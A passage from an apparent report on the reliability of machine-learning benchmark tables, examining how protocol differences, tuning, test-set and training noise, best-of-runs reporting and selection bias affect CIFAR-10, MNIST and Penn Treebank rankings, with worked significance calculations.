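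The relaunched paperswithcode.co already uses AI to fill in scores for new papers. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, so software could now check the old tables better than the SciLead results suggest. Such a check would still need a set of papers that people have read carefully, like SciLead's 43, because the old tables can't be used to check themselves.

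## Comparability and noise: whether a gap between two rows means anything

Two rows can each repeat their papers correctly and still be a poor guide to which method is better. Readers usually credit the gap between two scores to the methods named in the rows, but the gap has three parts:

gap between two rows = effect of the method + effect of the protocol + luck

A score in a results table combines the effects of the method, the protocol (conditions such as augmentation and ensembling), and luck, which comes from the choice of test images and from randomness in training. The table shows only the total, so anyone who wants to know the effect of the method has to estimate the other two.

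### What lay behind the top CIFAR-10 scores

The CIFAR-10 table in *Classification datasets results* ranks fractional max-pooling first at 96.53% accuracy, the All Convolutional Net second at 95.59%, and a person's score fourth at 94%.

Image-recognition networks shrink a picture in stages, usually by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block (max-pooling). Each stage halves the width and height, so a small picture allows only a few stages. Graham (2014), in *Fractional Max-Pooling*, reduced the width and height by a factor of about 1.26 instead of 2, which left room for 12 stages. The blocks then have uneven sizes, and their arrangement changes on every pass, so one network can give different answers for the same picture. Graham combined the answers from repeated passes over each test picture. The error was 4.50% after one pass, 3.67% after 12 and 3.47% after 100. Benenson's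 row uses the 100-pass result.

Graham also trained the network on heavily altered copies of the pictures, rotated, reflected, stretched, sheared and shifted in colour. A network with ordinary two-by-two pooling had recently won a Kaggle contest on CIFAR-10 with an error of 4.47%, using the same augmentation. With one pass per picture, the new method was slightly behind the old one, so its whole lead came from repetition. Repetition is arguably part of Graham's method, because an ordinary network gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture. But researchers can also average an ordinary network's answers over shifted or mirrored copies, and readers of the table could not tell that one row had used 100 times as much computation per picture as another.

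In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted to find out how simple a good network could be. Their All Convolutional Net replaces pooling with ordinary layers that skip positions, and its main design has only about 1.3 million weights (the numbers a network learns). Its error on CIFAR-10 was 9.08% without augmentation and 7.25% with mirrored copies and shifts of up to five pixels. After learning of Graham's results, they trained a version with more than 50 million weights using his kind of augmentation. Benenson's table lists this version, which had an error of 4.41%. The smaller network would have been 13th with augmentation and 24th without it.

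In their own paper, Springenberg and colleagues listed these results separately for no, light and heavy data augmentation. The first two lists show how much augmentation affects the results.

| Method | Error without augmentation | Error with light augmentation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout | 11.68% | 9.38% | 2.30 points |
| Network in Network | 10.41% | 8.81% | 1.60 points |
| Deeply-Supervised Nets | 9.69% | 7.97% | 1.72 points |
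| All Convolutional Net | 9.08% | 7.25% | 1.83 points |

The four methods rank in the same order in both columns, so a table that used either protocol throughout would have ranked them consistently. A table that mixed the two could easily have reversed neighbouring methods, because light augmentation improved every method by more than the gap between neighbours. For example, Network in Network with augmentation beats the All Convolutional Net without it.

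One paper could enter different tables under different protocols. Graham's CIFAR-100 row (73.61% accuracy) and MNIST row (0.32% error) both come from 12 passes with no augmentation. A single pass on MNIST gave 0.50% error, which would have moved that row from eighth place to 23rd.

The human score comes from 400 pictures that Andrej Karpathy sorted by hand. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he blamed his mistakes on pictures that were "really unfair". Benenson's table ranks this informal test by one person as another method, alongside networks tested on 10,000 pictures.

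### The DropConnect record on MNIST

The top MNIST row in Benenson's table, at 0.21% error, is for DropConnect, which randomly switches off some of a network's connections for each training example so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (2013), Wan, Zeiler and colleagues compared it with dropout, which switches off whole units, and with the same network trained without either. They trained five networks in each case and reported both their average individual error and their error when they pooled their answers.

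| Training digits | Method | One network, average error | Five networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | neither | 0.77% | 0.67% |
| unaltered | dropout | 0.59% | 0.52% |
| unaltered | DropConnect | 0.63% | 0.57% |
| cropped, rotated and scaled | neither | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| cropped, rotated and scaled | dropout | 0.28% | 0.27% |
| cropped, rotated and scaled | DropConnect | 0.28% | 0.21% |

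Training on altered digits lowered the error of a single DropConnect network by 0.35 points, and pooling the answers of five such networks lowered it by another 0.07, to 0.21%. Five pooled networks without DropConnect also reached 0.21%. For a single network trained on altered digits, DropConnect lowered the error by 0.02 points, or two digits out of 10,000.

DropConnect helped on unaltered digits, but the row lists under DropConnect a record that the training recipe set without it. The same happened on SVHN's house numbers, where Benenson lists DropConnect at 1.94% error and Wan and colleagues also got 1.94% from five plain networks. On CIFAR-10, Benenson's figure of 90.68% accuracy comes from 12 networks, while a single network averaged 88.90%.

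These rows are all accurate. Wan and colleagues reported 0.21% as their best result, and the contributor copied it. But each row has only one score and one name, so readers naturally attribute the score to the named method.

### Older language models with better tuning

Tuning is also part of the protocol, and it is harder to see than augmentation. Before training a network, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how fast it learns and how much dropout it uses. They often spend more effort tuning their own new method than tuning the older method they compare it with.

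The Penn Treebank shows the result. Researchers calculate a language model's perplexity on this text as

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. In the ten ICLR 2018 submissions that Ruder discussed in *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, the baselines differed so much that a new model could look like a clear advance in one paper but would have lost to the baseline in another.

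Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested how much of the apparent progress came from tuning. They compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer rivals, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by a search program. An automatic tuner looked for the best settings for each over thousands of training runs. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank for networks with about 24 million weights, unless noted otherwise.

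| Design | Published scores | Score after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 in 2014; 69.0 in 2016 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 in 2016 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 in 2016 | 59.7 |

The LSTM ranked last on published scores but first after tuning. Even an LSTM with 10 million weights scored 59.6, which beat the published scores of both rivals. Some of the improvement since 2014 came from techniques invented since then, such as using the same word representations for input and output, which improved scores by about six points for every design. But those techniques worked for the old network as well as for the new ones, so they gave no reason to prefer a new design.

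Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's creators had already tuned it well, leaving less to gain. The LSTM also won clearly on a second text collection, Wikitext-2, but the three designs were almost level on a third, Enwik8. The safest reading is that the designs were closely matched and the published gaps mostly reflected how much effort had gone into each.

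To measure the effect of chance, they also retrained the best models from different random starting points. This changed the perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 between models trained in their way was statistically robust. The published gap between the highway network and NAS was 1.4, so chance probably didn't cause it. But tuning changed the highway network's perplexity by 3.2 points and NAS's by 4.3, so a gap can be too large for chance to explain and still be weak evidence of which design is better.

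### Luck in the choice of test images

The effect of luck in the test set has a simple formula. Suppose that a system would misread a share *p* of all possible pictures of the right kind, and that the test set is a random sample of *n* of them. The measured error rate then varies from one test set to another with a standard error of

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

This is the binomial standard error, the formula behind the margin of error in an opinion poll. Multiplying it by *n* gives the standard deviation of the number of mistakes, which for small error rates is roughly the square root of that number. A system that makes 21 mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test digits has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so it could easily have made 17 or 25 on another 10,000.

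For a comparison, both scores vary, and their variances add. If the systems made *k*₁ and *k*₂ mistakes, the gap measured in standard deviations is approximately

*z* = (*k*₂ − *k*₁) ÷ √(*k*₁ + *k*₂)

By convention, researchers call a gap significant if *z* is above 1.96, because luck alone produces a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The table applies the full formula, including the factor 1 − *p*, to four pairs of results.

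| Pair of results | Mistakes out of 10,000 | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: DropConnect and the committee of 35 networks | 21 and 23 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet and fractional max-pooling | 346 and 347 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10: All Convolutional Net and fractional max-pooling with one pass | 441 and 450 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10: fractional max-pooling with 100 passes and All Convolutional Net | 347 and 441 | 3.4 |

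Luck in which pictures the test set contains easily explains the first three gaps but not the fourth. The system that Graham ran 100 times over each picture really was better than the All Convolutional Net at recognising this kind of picture. Its protocol explains why, but you can't tell from a large *z* whether a gap comes from the protocol or the method.

The MNIST table is much harder to interpret because so many systems had nearly perfect scores. DropConnect's 21 mistakes are less than 1.96 standard deviations from the 35 mistakes in the 11th row. The 12th row, with 37 mistakes, is the first that differs significantly from DropConnect. The first 11 rows include results from 2010 to 2016, so by this calculation six years of top results are statistically indistinguishable. If the true error rates were 0.21% and 0.23%, a test set would need about 860,000 digits to have an 80% chance of showing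 a significant difference.

Karpathy's score is even less certain, since it is based on about 24 mistakes in 400 pictures. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 91.2% to 95.9%, so he could have placed anywhere from second to about 22nd in the table. Graham's 96.53% is above the interval, but we can't tell from the table whether the All Convolutional Net was better than this one person, let alone people in general.

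The formula also assumes that researchers tested each system once. If they tried many versions and published the one with the fewest mistakes, part of the lead comes from selecting a lucky result, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Two systems on the same test set

The calculation above assumes the two scores came from separate sets of images. Systems in a results table are usually tested on the same images, and some images are hard for nearly every system. If a test set happens to contain many badly written sevens, both scores fall, but the gap between them changes much less.

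A paired test takes account of this. Let *b* be the number of images that only the first system gets wrong, and *c* the number that only the second gets wrong. Images that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap, which is simply *c* − *b*. If the two systems are equally good, each of the remaining images is as likely to count against one as against the other, like a coin toss. The gap in standard deviations is then

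*z* = (*c* − *b*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two systems using only the examples that exactly one of them gets wrong, *b* + *c* in total. The more mistakes the systems share, the smaller *b* + *c* becomes, and the more statistically significant a given gap is. The table shows the test applied to the two leading MNIST results under three assumptions about how many digits both systems misread.

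| Misread by both | Only DropConnect wrong | Only the committee wrong | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 23 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

Even if the committee had made all of DropConnect's mistakes and two more, the evidence would be no stronger than two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. A gap of five images or fewer can never be significant at the 5% level under this test, because five tosses all land the same way with probability 2 ÷ 2⁵, or 6.3%. A gap of six can be, since the probability for six tosses is 3.1%. DropConnect's lead of two digits and DenseNet's lead of one photograph were therefore too small to pass.

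Pairing the results makes a larger gap more significant when the two models share mistakes. If Graham's network and the All Convolutional Net shared 200 of their mistakes, the gap of 94 images between them would be 4.8 standard deviations instead of 3.4. On MNIST, the significance of many gaps depends on how many mistakes the models share. The fifth row has eight more errors than DropConnect, a gap that could be significant if the mistakes overlap almost completely but could easily be due to chance if they don't.

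The tables list only total scores, so readers can't run a paired test on the gap between two rows. That test needs each system's answer to every image, and volunteers copying scores from papers had no access to those answers. Sotabench, which ran the models itself, could in principle have kept them.

### Luck in training

Training also makes scores vary randomly. A network starts from random weights, sees the training examples in random order, and often uses random augmentation or dropout. Researchers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of these random choices. Changing the seed changes the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two methods. The five Shake-Shake runs on CIFAR-10 used the same design and settings, but the number of mistakes ranged from 272 to 295.

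In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these effects on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, labelling the objects in photographs pixel by pixel, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text implies another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system. For each source of variation, they trained a network 200 times, changing only the seed for that source.

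The choice of data caused the most variance. The researchers measured this by drawing new training sets at random from the available examples and testing on examples they had left out. Random starting weights, the source that researchers most often check, generally caused less than half as much variance. The choice of hyperparameters mattered about as much as the starting weights, even with an automatic search of up to 200 trials each time. The binomial formula predicted the variation from the choice of data quite well on the three classification tasks where they checked it, which supports applying it to the rows of an old table.

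Bouthillier and colleagues then plotted scores from Papers with Code by year, with a band for the noise they had measured, and marked which improvements on the previous record were probably significant. The noise was about as large as a typical step from one record to the next. They set a threshold of 1.995σ to match the average published improvement, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.645 × √2 × σ, or about 2.3σ. By this measure, the average published improvement was slightly too small to establish with one run of each method.

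The plot somewhat understates the published records because its noise band treats each score as if it came from a separate sample of test data. Systems on a leaderboard share a test set, so a paired test would probably accept some of the improvements that the plot marks as insignificant. Still, the plot used only Papers with Code's better-known results, where researchers had the most rivals to compare against, and it is hard to see why improvements on obscure benchmarks would be any more reliable.

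The researchers also simulated comparing two methods by running each once. This missed about 75% of the real improvements and accepted about 10% of the false ones. They recommend training both methods repeatedly, with the same data split and seeds for each pair of runs, and accepting the new method only if it seems likely to win at least three times out of four. A reliable comparison takes about 29 pairs. Hardly any row in the old tables could have met that standard. Only ten of the 165 rows in Benenson's classification tables have a margin of error, all of them for STL-10.

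### Two proposals for reporting uncertainty

In *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties*, Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues (2022) proposed printing the binomial interval beside each accuracy. This takes less computation than earlier remedies because the interval depends only on the score and the size of the test set. They tested the idea by training three kinds of network on ten categories of ImageNet pictures, with 20 splits of the data and six random seeds, for 360 runs in all. The formula matched the spread of the scores from a single seed, but its intervals were consistently too narrow for the scores from all six, because it doesn't account for random variation in training.

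Steinbach and colleagues also redrew a chart from a spotlight paper at the ICLR 2022 conference, which had concluded that adding a certain kind of layer significantly improved a standard image network. They estimated the accuracies from the published chart and added 95% intervals. The interval for every improved version overlapped with the original network's. None of the four published reviews had raised this point.

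Overlap is a crude test, however. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is about 2.8 times its standard error, well past the usual threshold of 1.96. Checking for overlap also fails to account for the networks' shared test set. The redrawn chart leaves the claimed improvement unestablished but does not rule it out. Steinbach and colleagues call the intervals a first step and recommend McNemar's test for a firm conclusion.

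*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a rule for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the old and new methods with the same seeds and record the gain for each seed. They may claim an improvement only if a 95% interval for the average gain lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a probability below 5%. This test reverses the signs of the gains at random to estimate how often chance would produce an average as large as the real one.

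Du tried the rule on small changes to image and text classifiers, with three seeds each. One change raised accuracy on a collection of news articles by an average of 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. An ordinary unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.3%, but the sign-flip test gave 24%, so the rule rejected this improvement, as it did all the others.

Three gains have only 2³ = 8 patterns of plus and minus signs, and the two most extreme are all plus and all minus. The sign-flip probability can therefore hardly fall below 2/8, or 25%, however large the gains are. With five seeds the minimum is still 6.3%, although Du suggests that the rule becomes less strict with five or more. Six is the smallest number of seeds that can pass, for the same reason that a gap on a shared test set must be at least six images. Du's check for false alarms is also uninformative because it compared a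 network with itself using the same seeds, which made every gain exactly zero.

Du's experiments show how unreliable a single run can be. Label smoothing, a small change to the training objective, improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.29 points in the single comparison and by 1.82 on average over three. Stronger augmentation improved it by 0.32 points in the single comparison and by 0.93 on average. The single runs make label smoothing look about seven times as good as stronger augmentation, but the averages suggest that it was about twice as good.

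### New images for old benchmarks

Formulas can estimate how much scores would change on new test images, and three groups of experiments have measured it directly. Besides luck, the researchers worried that the field's methods might have become specialised to the existing test images, because the whole field had used the same test sets for years to decide which ideas to keep.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 pictures. The original pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword, which still contained many suitable unused ones. Recht and colleagues matched the original mix of keywords, including the large share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes. One of them chose about 9,000 candidates by following the original instructions, and another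 removed unclear ones. They deleted near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 pictures and ran no network on the new set until it was finished.

They then tested 30 models whose accuracy on the original set ranged from about 80% to 97%. Every model did worse on the new pictures, and the table shows some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on new test set | Change in rank |
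|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout (a kind of augmentation) | 97.1% | 93.0% | 0 |
| ShakeDrop | 96.9% | 92.3% | +3 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | −4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | +2 |
| DenseNet, a small version | 95.5% | 87.6% | −2 |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | −1 |

The drop was about eight points for many standard networks, which Recht and colleagues equate to several years of progress on the benchmark. But the order stayed much the same, and the new accuracy followed the old one closely along a straight line:

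new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5 points

Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to about 1.6 points on the new one. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been fitting their methods to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop probably came from small differences between the two sets of pictures, to which all the networks were surprisingly sensitive.

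Small leads were unreliable. Among the 25 models with original scores above 88%, several pairs changed places on the new test set, and the largest lead to be reversed was 0.8 points. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because a score of 90% on the new set's 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, also retested MNIST classifiers, using lost test images. The original test set had 60,000 digits, but the makers of MNIST distributed only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed all 60,000 from the NIST source, which gave them 50,000 test digits that no researcher had used in 25 years. The error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of the classifiers remained broadly reliable. They note that this agrees with the CIFAR-10 retest and with its successor on ImageNet, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).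 They attribute the reliable ranking to pairing, since the chance choice of digits affects classifiers tested on the same set in much the same way.

Even a test on the 50,000 recovered digits could not reliably rank the top entries in Benenson's MNIST table. Models with error rates of 0.21% and 0.23% would make 105 and 115 mistakes, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations before accounting for pairing.

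The retests support the broad order of the rows in the old tables but not the exact scores. A network listed at 93% on CIFAR-10 classified 93% of that test set correctly, and it might get 85% on very similar pictures. A lead of several points is very likely real, but most neighbouring rows are much closer. In Benenson's CIFAR-10 table, only ten of the 48 gaps between consecutive rows are larger than 0.8 points. The first two rows are 0.94 points apart, so their order would probably be the same on a new test set.

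However, Recht and colleagues tested finished networks, including whatever augmentation and tuning had gone into them. Their results make it more credible that Graham's 100-pass system was the best classifier in the table, but they can't show that fractional max-pooling was the reason.

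## Selection: which results were likely to enter a table

A table that is missing half its results at random still gives roughly the right picture. The average score, the spread of scores and the gap between two kinds of network all come out about the same, only less precisely. Selection bias arises when the chance of entering the table depends on the score, or on something related to it. If result *i* has score *x*ᵢ and probability *p*ᵢ of being listed, then

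average in the table ≈ true average + covariance of *p* and *x* ÷ average of *p*

The covariance between a result's score and its chance of being listed is zero when every result has the same chance, however small, and positive when better results have higher chances. Suppose ten methods have 90% accuracy and ten have 94%, so the true average is 92%. If volunteers list each method with a probability of one half, the table is about 50% complete and averages about 92%. If they list 80% of the better methods and 20% of the worse ones, the table is still 50% complete, but its average is 93.2%.

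Nobody recorded how likely different kinds of result were to enter the old tables, but some kinds were more likely than others to drop out at each step between an experiment and a table row.

| Step | Results likely to drop out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish the work | failed attempts | counts from other fields and one corner of machine learning |
| The paper reports a gain | methods with no advantage over their rivals | indirect |
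| The paper is on arXiv, in English, with code | work that is harder to find or rerun | a count for arXiv, mostly argument for the rest |
| An author or a fan submits it | results that nobody wants to show off | mostly argument |
| The maintainer accepts it | obscure preprints and new datasets | written rules |
| The contributor keeps the best number | weaker variants and ordinary runs | the rows themselves |

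### Publication and the pressure to report a gain

The best measurements of unpublished failure come from outside machine learning, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects several. Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share with positive results was above 80% after 1999, peaking at 88.6% in 2005. Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the outcome. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% had positive results, compared with 44% of the 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, so unpublished failures may not explain all of the difference.

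The closest measurement in machine learning concerns programs that solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results. They also reviewed 82 articles on such programs. Researchers claimed to beat traditional methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

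McGreivy and Hakim then examined 60 articles that compared a new method's accuracy with that of standard solvers. Only seven also compared efficiency. They infer that researchers usually report comparisons they win and seldom those they lose. There seems to be no similar count for papers on CIFAR-10 or the Penn Treebank, so the size of the effect there can only be guessed.

Explanations for missing negative results are easier to find than counts of them. According to *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), authors hold back negative results and journals reject them, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Even authors with a positive result may leave out earlier failures for fear of devaluing the work. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) also attributes the problem to both gatekeeping and incentives. It mentions a workshop for unexpected negative results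 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but argues that much more is needed. Readers of the tables can therefore see which ideas worked but not how many similar ideas failed.

Even an honest, complete paper can be unpublishable if its method doesn't beat the best earlier result, which puts pressure on researchers to report a gain. Koch and colleagues cite the need for state-of-the-art results on established benchmarks as a known barrier to new ideas, and Ott and colleagues write that such results still heavily influence whether papers are accepted.

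Authors apparently needed some advantage over the rivals they had chosen, such as speed or simplicity, but not the overall record. In *Classification datasets results*, the best CIFAR-10 score with a 2014 venue is 93.72%, and only two of the 24 rows with a 2015 venue beat it. The lowest row, at 75.86%, is FLSCNN, whose main attraction was that it trained in minutes. This selection still makes the average row better than the average method that people tried, but the table also includes methods that set no record.

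### arXiv, English and code

Papers with Code accepted any result that was publicly available in a preprint repository, conference proceedings or a journal, but volunteers were more likely to come across arXiv papers. Koch and colleagues note that once a person had added a task or dataset, the site's software searched arXiv for other papers that used it. *LEGOBench* matches 43,105 of the site's 70,559 leaderboard entries, or 61%, to arXiv papers. The true share must be higher, because the arXiv collection used for matching ended in July 2022 and the leaderboard data came from June 2023. *CoCon* (2023), a dataset built partly from Papers with Code, notes that most of the site's publications link to copies on arXiv.

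A high share of arXiv papers in the tables isn't proof of bias, since many machine learning researchers post their papers there. Measuring the bias would require the arXiv share of all papers with benchmark results. Any bias probably favours groups that post early, which adds to the lean towards recent work found in other counts.

The tables may have favored results published in English, but nobody seems to have counted those published in other languages. Every paper title in Benenson's five classification tables is in English, but so are most papers in the field. Any omission of results in other languages probably matters little for image benchmarks and more for language tasks. NLP-progress links to a separate website for more Chinese tasks and results.

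None of the tables required code, but having it may have helped a result get listed. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Stojnic counts more than 120,000 papers on Papers with Code, 23,000 of them (about 19%) with code. Of the 25 MNIST rows that the site inherited from EFF, 15 (60%) link to code. Code may not be the reason those results were listed, since well-known papers attract both volunteers who list them and programmers who reimplement them. Either way, the tables lean towards methods that other people could run and build on.

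### Who sent in a row and who accepted it

Authors had good reason to submit their own results. Koch and colleagues describe benchmark performance as a form of "scientific capital", which the field uses to rank researchers and their work. A place near the top of a public table was free publicity for the paper. Ruder appealed to this motive in *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, where he told readers to send a pull request if he had missed "your new state-of-the-art result". An author whose method would have ranked twentieth had much less to gain by submitting it.

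The number of rows that authors submitted for their own papers is unknown. Benenson's published pages don't list who submitted each result. Most contributors to NLP-progress made a single commit, which is consistent with authors adding their own paper, but confirming this would require matching contributors' names to the papers.

Fans of a method or dataset also added rows, but only for work they had heard of. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) warns that because volunteers had to add datasets to Papers with Code by hand, the collection might favour popular ones, but it does not measure this bias.

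Benenson's open invitation on *Who is the best at X* did not favour any particular group. Ruder's exception for influential preprints probably favoured established groups, because a preprint from a famous laboratory can seem influential within days, while one by unknown authors rarely does.

A contributor could meet Ruder's two-result minimum for new tables with the record and one other score, so the rule ensured that a table included the record but left the remaining results to later contributors.

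Papers with Code hardly filtered submissions. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 566 of the site's leaderboards for very large models, about five years after the site's leaderboards opened. On all 566, registered users could submit, edit or remove results directly, with minimal review. Collecting scores that other people have computed is the least work for a table's operators, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but the table is then only as reliable as its sources. Users could in principle have deleted rivals' results, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

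### One number from each paper

The last step is the easiest to check. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) tests six versions of the same design on CIFAR-10, but Benenson's table has only one row for the paper. The paper's results are below, with the number of weights in each network.

| Layers | Weights | Error | In Benenson's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% | no |
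| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% | no |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% | no |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% | no |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% | yes, as 93.57% accuracy |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% | no |

The omitted rows contain much of what a network designer would want to know. Up to 110 layers, each deeper network made fewer mistakes, but the 1,202-layer network did worse than the 32-layer one. The researchers thought it had overfit because it was too large for such a small dataset. The 20-layer network, with only 270,000 weights, reached 91.25% accuracy, slightly above the 91.2% that Benenson lists for Network in Network.

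The tables left out resource use in the same way. Benenson's columns don't include the number of weights, training time or computation per image, and the second-best CIFAR-10 result comes from a network with more than 50 million weights. Timmer and colleagues cite critics who object that tables of best scores ignore compactness, energy use and fairness. Such tables also seldom show how much accuracy a reader would lose by using a simple method that needs less computation, such as logistic regression.

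The 93.57% accuracy is also the best of five runs. The researchers trained the 110-layer network five times and got an average error of 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. They listed the best run's error of 6.43% first and the average in brackets, and a contributor used the first number. With the average, the row would fall from eighth place to ninth.

The same thing happened to the highway network, an earlier design for very deep networks. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) reports 92.40% on CIFAR-10 with an average of 92.31%, and 67.76% on CIFAR-100 with an average of 67.61%. Benenson's tables list the higher figure for both. On CIFAR-100, the average would have put the highway network 16th instead of 14th. A shift of one or two places is small, but it is always in the same direction and benefits researchers who can do more runs.

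### How far luck lifts the best score

Keeping the best also inflates the top of a table when every paper reports a single honest run. Suppose that *n* systems are equally good, with a true accuracy of μ, and that each score differs from μ by independent random noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that one score lies below μ + *zs* is Φ(*z*), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*. The chance that all *n* scores lie below it is Φ(*z*)ⁿ, and this is also the chance that the best score does. Averaging over the possible values of the best score gives

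expected best score = μ + *s* × *m*(*n*), where *m*(*n*) = ∫ *z* · *n* · φ(*z*) · Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. The value of *m* is zero for one system, 1.16 for five, and about 2.24 for 49, the number of rows in Benenson's CIFAR-10 table.

The five runs of the 110-layer network provide a quick check of the formula, since runs of one network are equally good by definition. The best run should beat the average by 1.16 × 0.16, or 0.19 points. The actual difference was 0.18.

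To turn this into points of CIFAR-10 accuracy for 49 systems, we need a value for *s*. The standard deviation of 0.16 points covers luck in training only. At 93% accuracy, the binomial formula gives another 0.255 points for luck in the choice of 10,000 test images. Together they make

*s* = √(0.16² + 0.255²) ≈ 0.30 points

The best of 49 equally good systems would then score about 0.67 points (2.24 × 0.30) above its true accuracy, a difference of 67 images.

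This is an upper bound because all 49 systems faced the same test images, so they shared some of their luck. If a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all the systems, the advantage of the best over the rest shrinks to

*m*(*n*) × *s* × √(1 − ρ)

If the choice of test images affected every system equally, only training luck would separate the systems, and the top row's advantage would be 2.24 × 0.16, or 0.36 points. With one run per system, the advantage is therefore between 0.36 and 0.67 points. If every group instead published the best of five runs, the top row would be the best of 245 runs, and training luck alone would give it an advantage of about 0.45 points.

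The real systems differed widely, with scores from 75.86% to 96.53%, so a method near the bottom had no chance of reaching the top by luck. Fractional max-pooling led the next row by 0.94 points, more than luck would be expected to give the top scorer among 49 equally good systems. Luck matters more further down the table. The rows from sixth to 13th place span 0.81 points. Eight equally good systems would span 2.85 standard deviations on average, which is between 0.46 and 0.86 points here, so luck could account for more than half of the 0.81 points and possibly all of them.

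### Popular benchmarks get more tries

Luck also produces records without any progress. Suppose that equally good systems appear one after another. The *n*th is the best so far with probability 1/*n*, because each of the *n* is equally likely to be the best. Adding up these chances gives

expected number of records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

Eckersley and Nasser's CIFAR-10 table has 55 rows and nine records. About 4.6 records would be expected from luck alone, including the first result, which counts because there is nothing to beat. The count of nine is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it seems, but the progress was real, since the error fell from 20% to 3.47% over those rows, far more than noise could produce.

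Selection matters when comparing benchmarks because researchers' attention to them is very uneven. Ott and colleagues counted the papers with results on each dataset that had its first results on Papers with Code in 2018. The top 22% of language datasets and the top 21% of computer vision datasets each drew as many papers as the rest of their field's datasets combined. Across datasets from all years, the figures were 10% for language and 5% for vision.

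Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within tasks, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a slower rise in language tasks.

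Ott and colleagues also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. The median number of papers per dataset was 14 in the popular group and two in the other. The next table applies the two formulas to these medians, to Benenson's 49 rows, and to the 863 entries in the ImageNet leaderboard, the largest on Papers with Code.

| Number of equally good systems | Expected lead of the best over the true accuracy | Expected number of records |
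|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.70*s* | 3.3 |
| 49 | 2.24*s* | 4.5 |
| 863 | 3.20*s* | 7.3 |

Even if all the systems were equally good, a typical popular dataset would show more than twice as many records as a typical unpopular one. Popular benchmarks also attract more good ideas, so some of their extra records reflect real progress. A record count needs to be read alongside the number of entries, because a small benchmark with few records may have had few attempts rather than a lack of progress.

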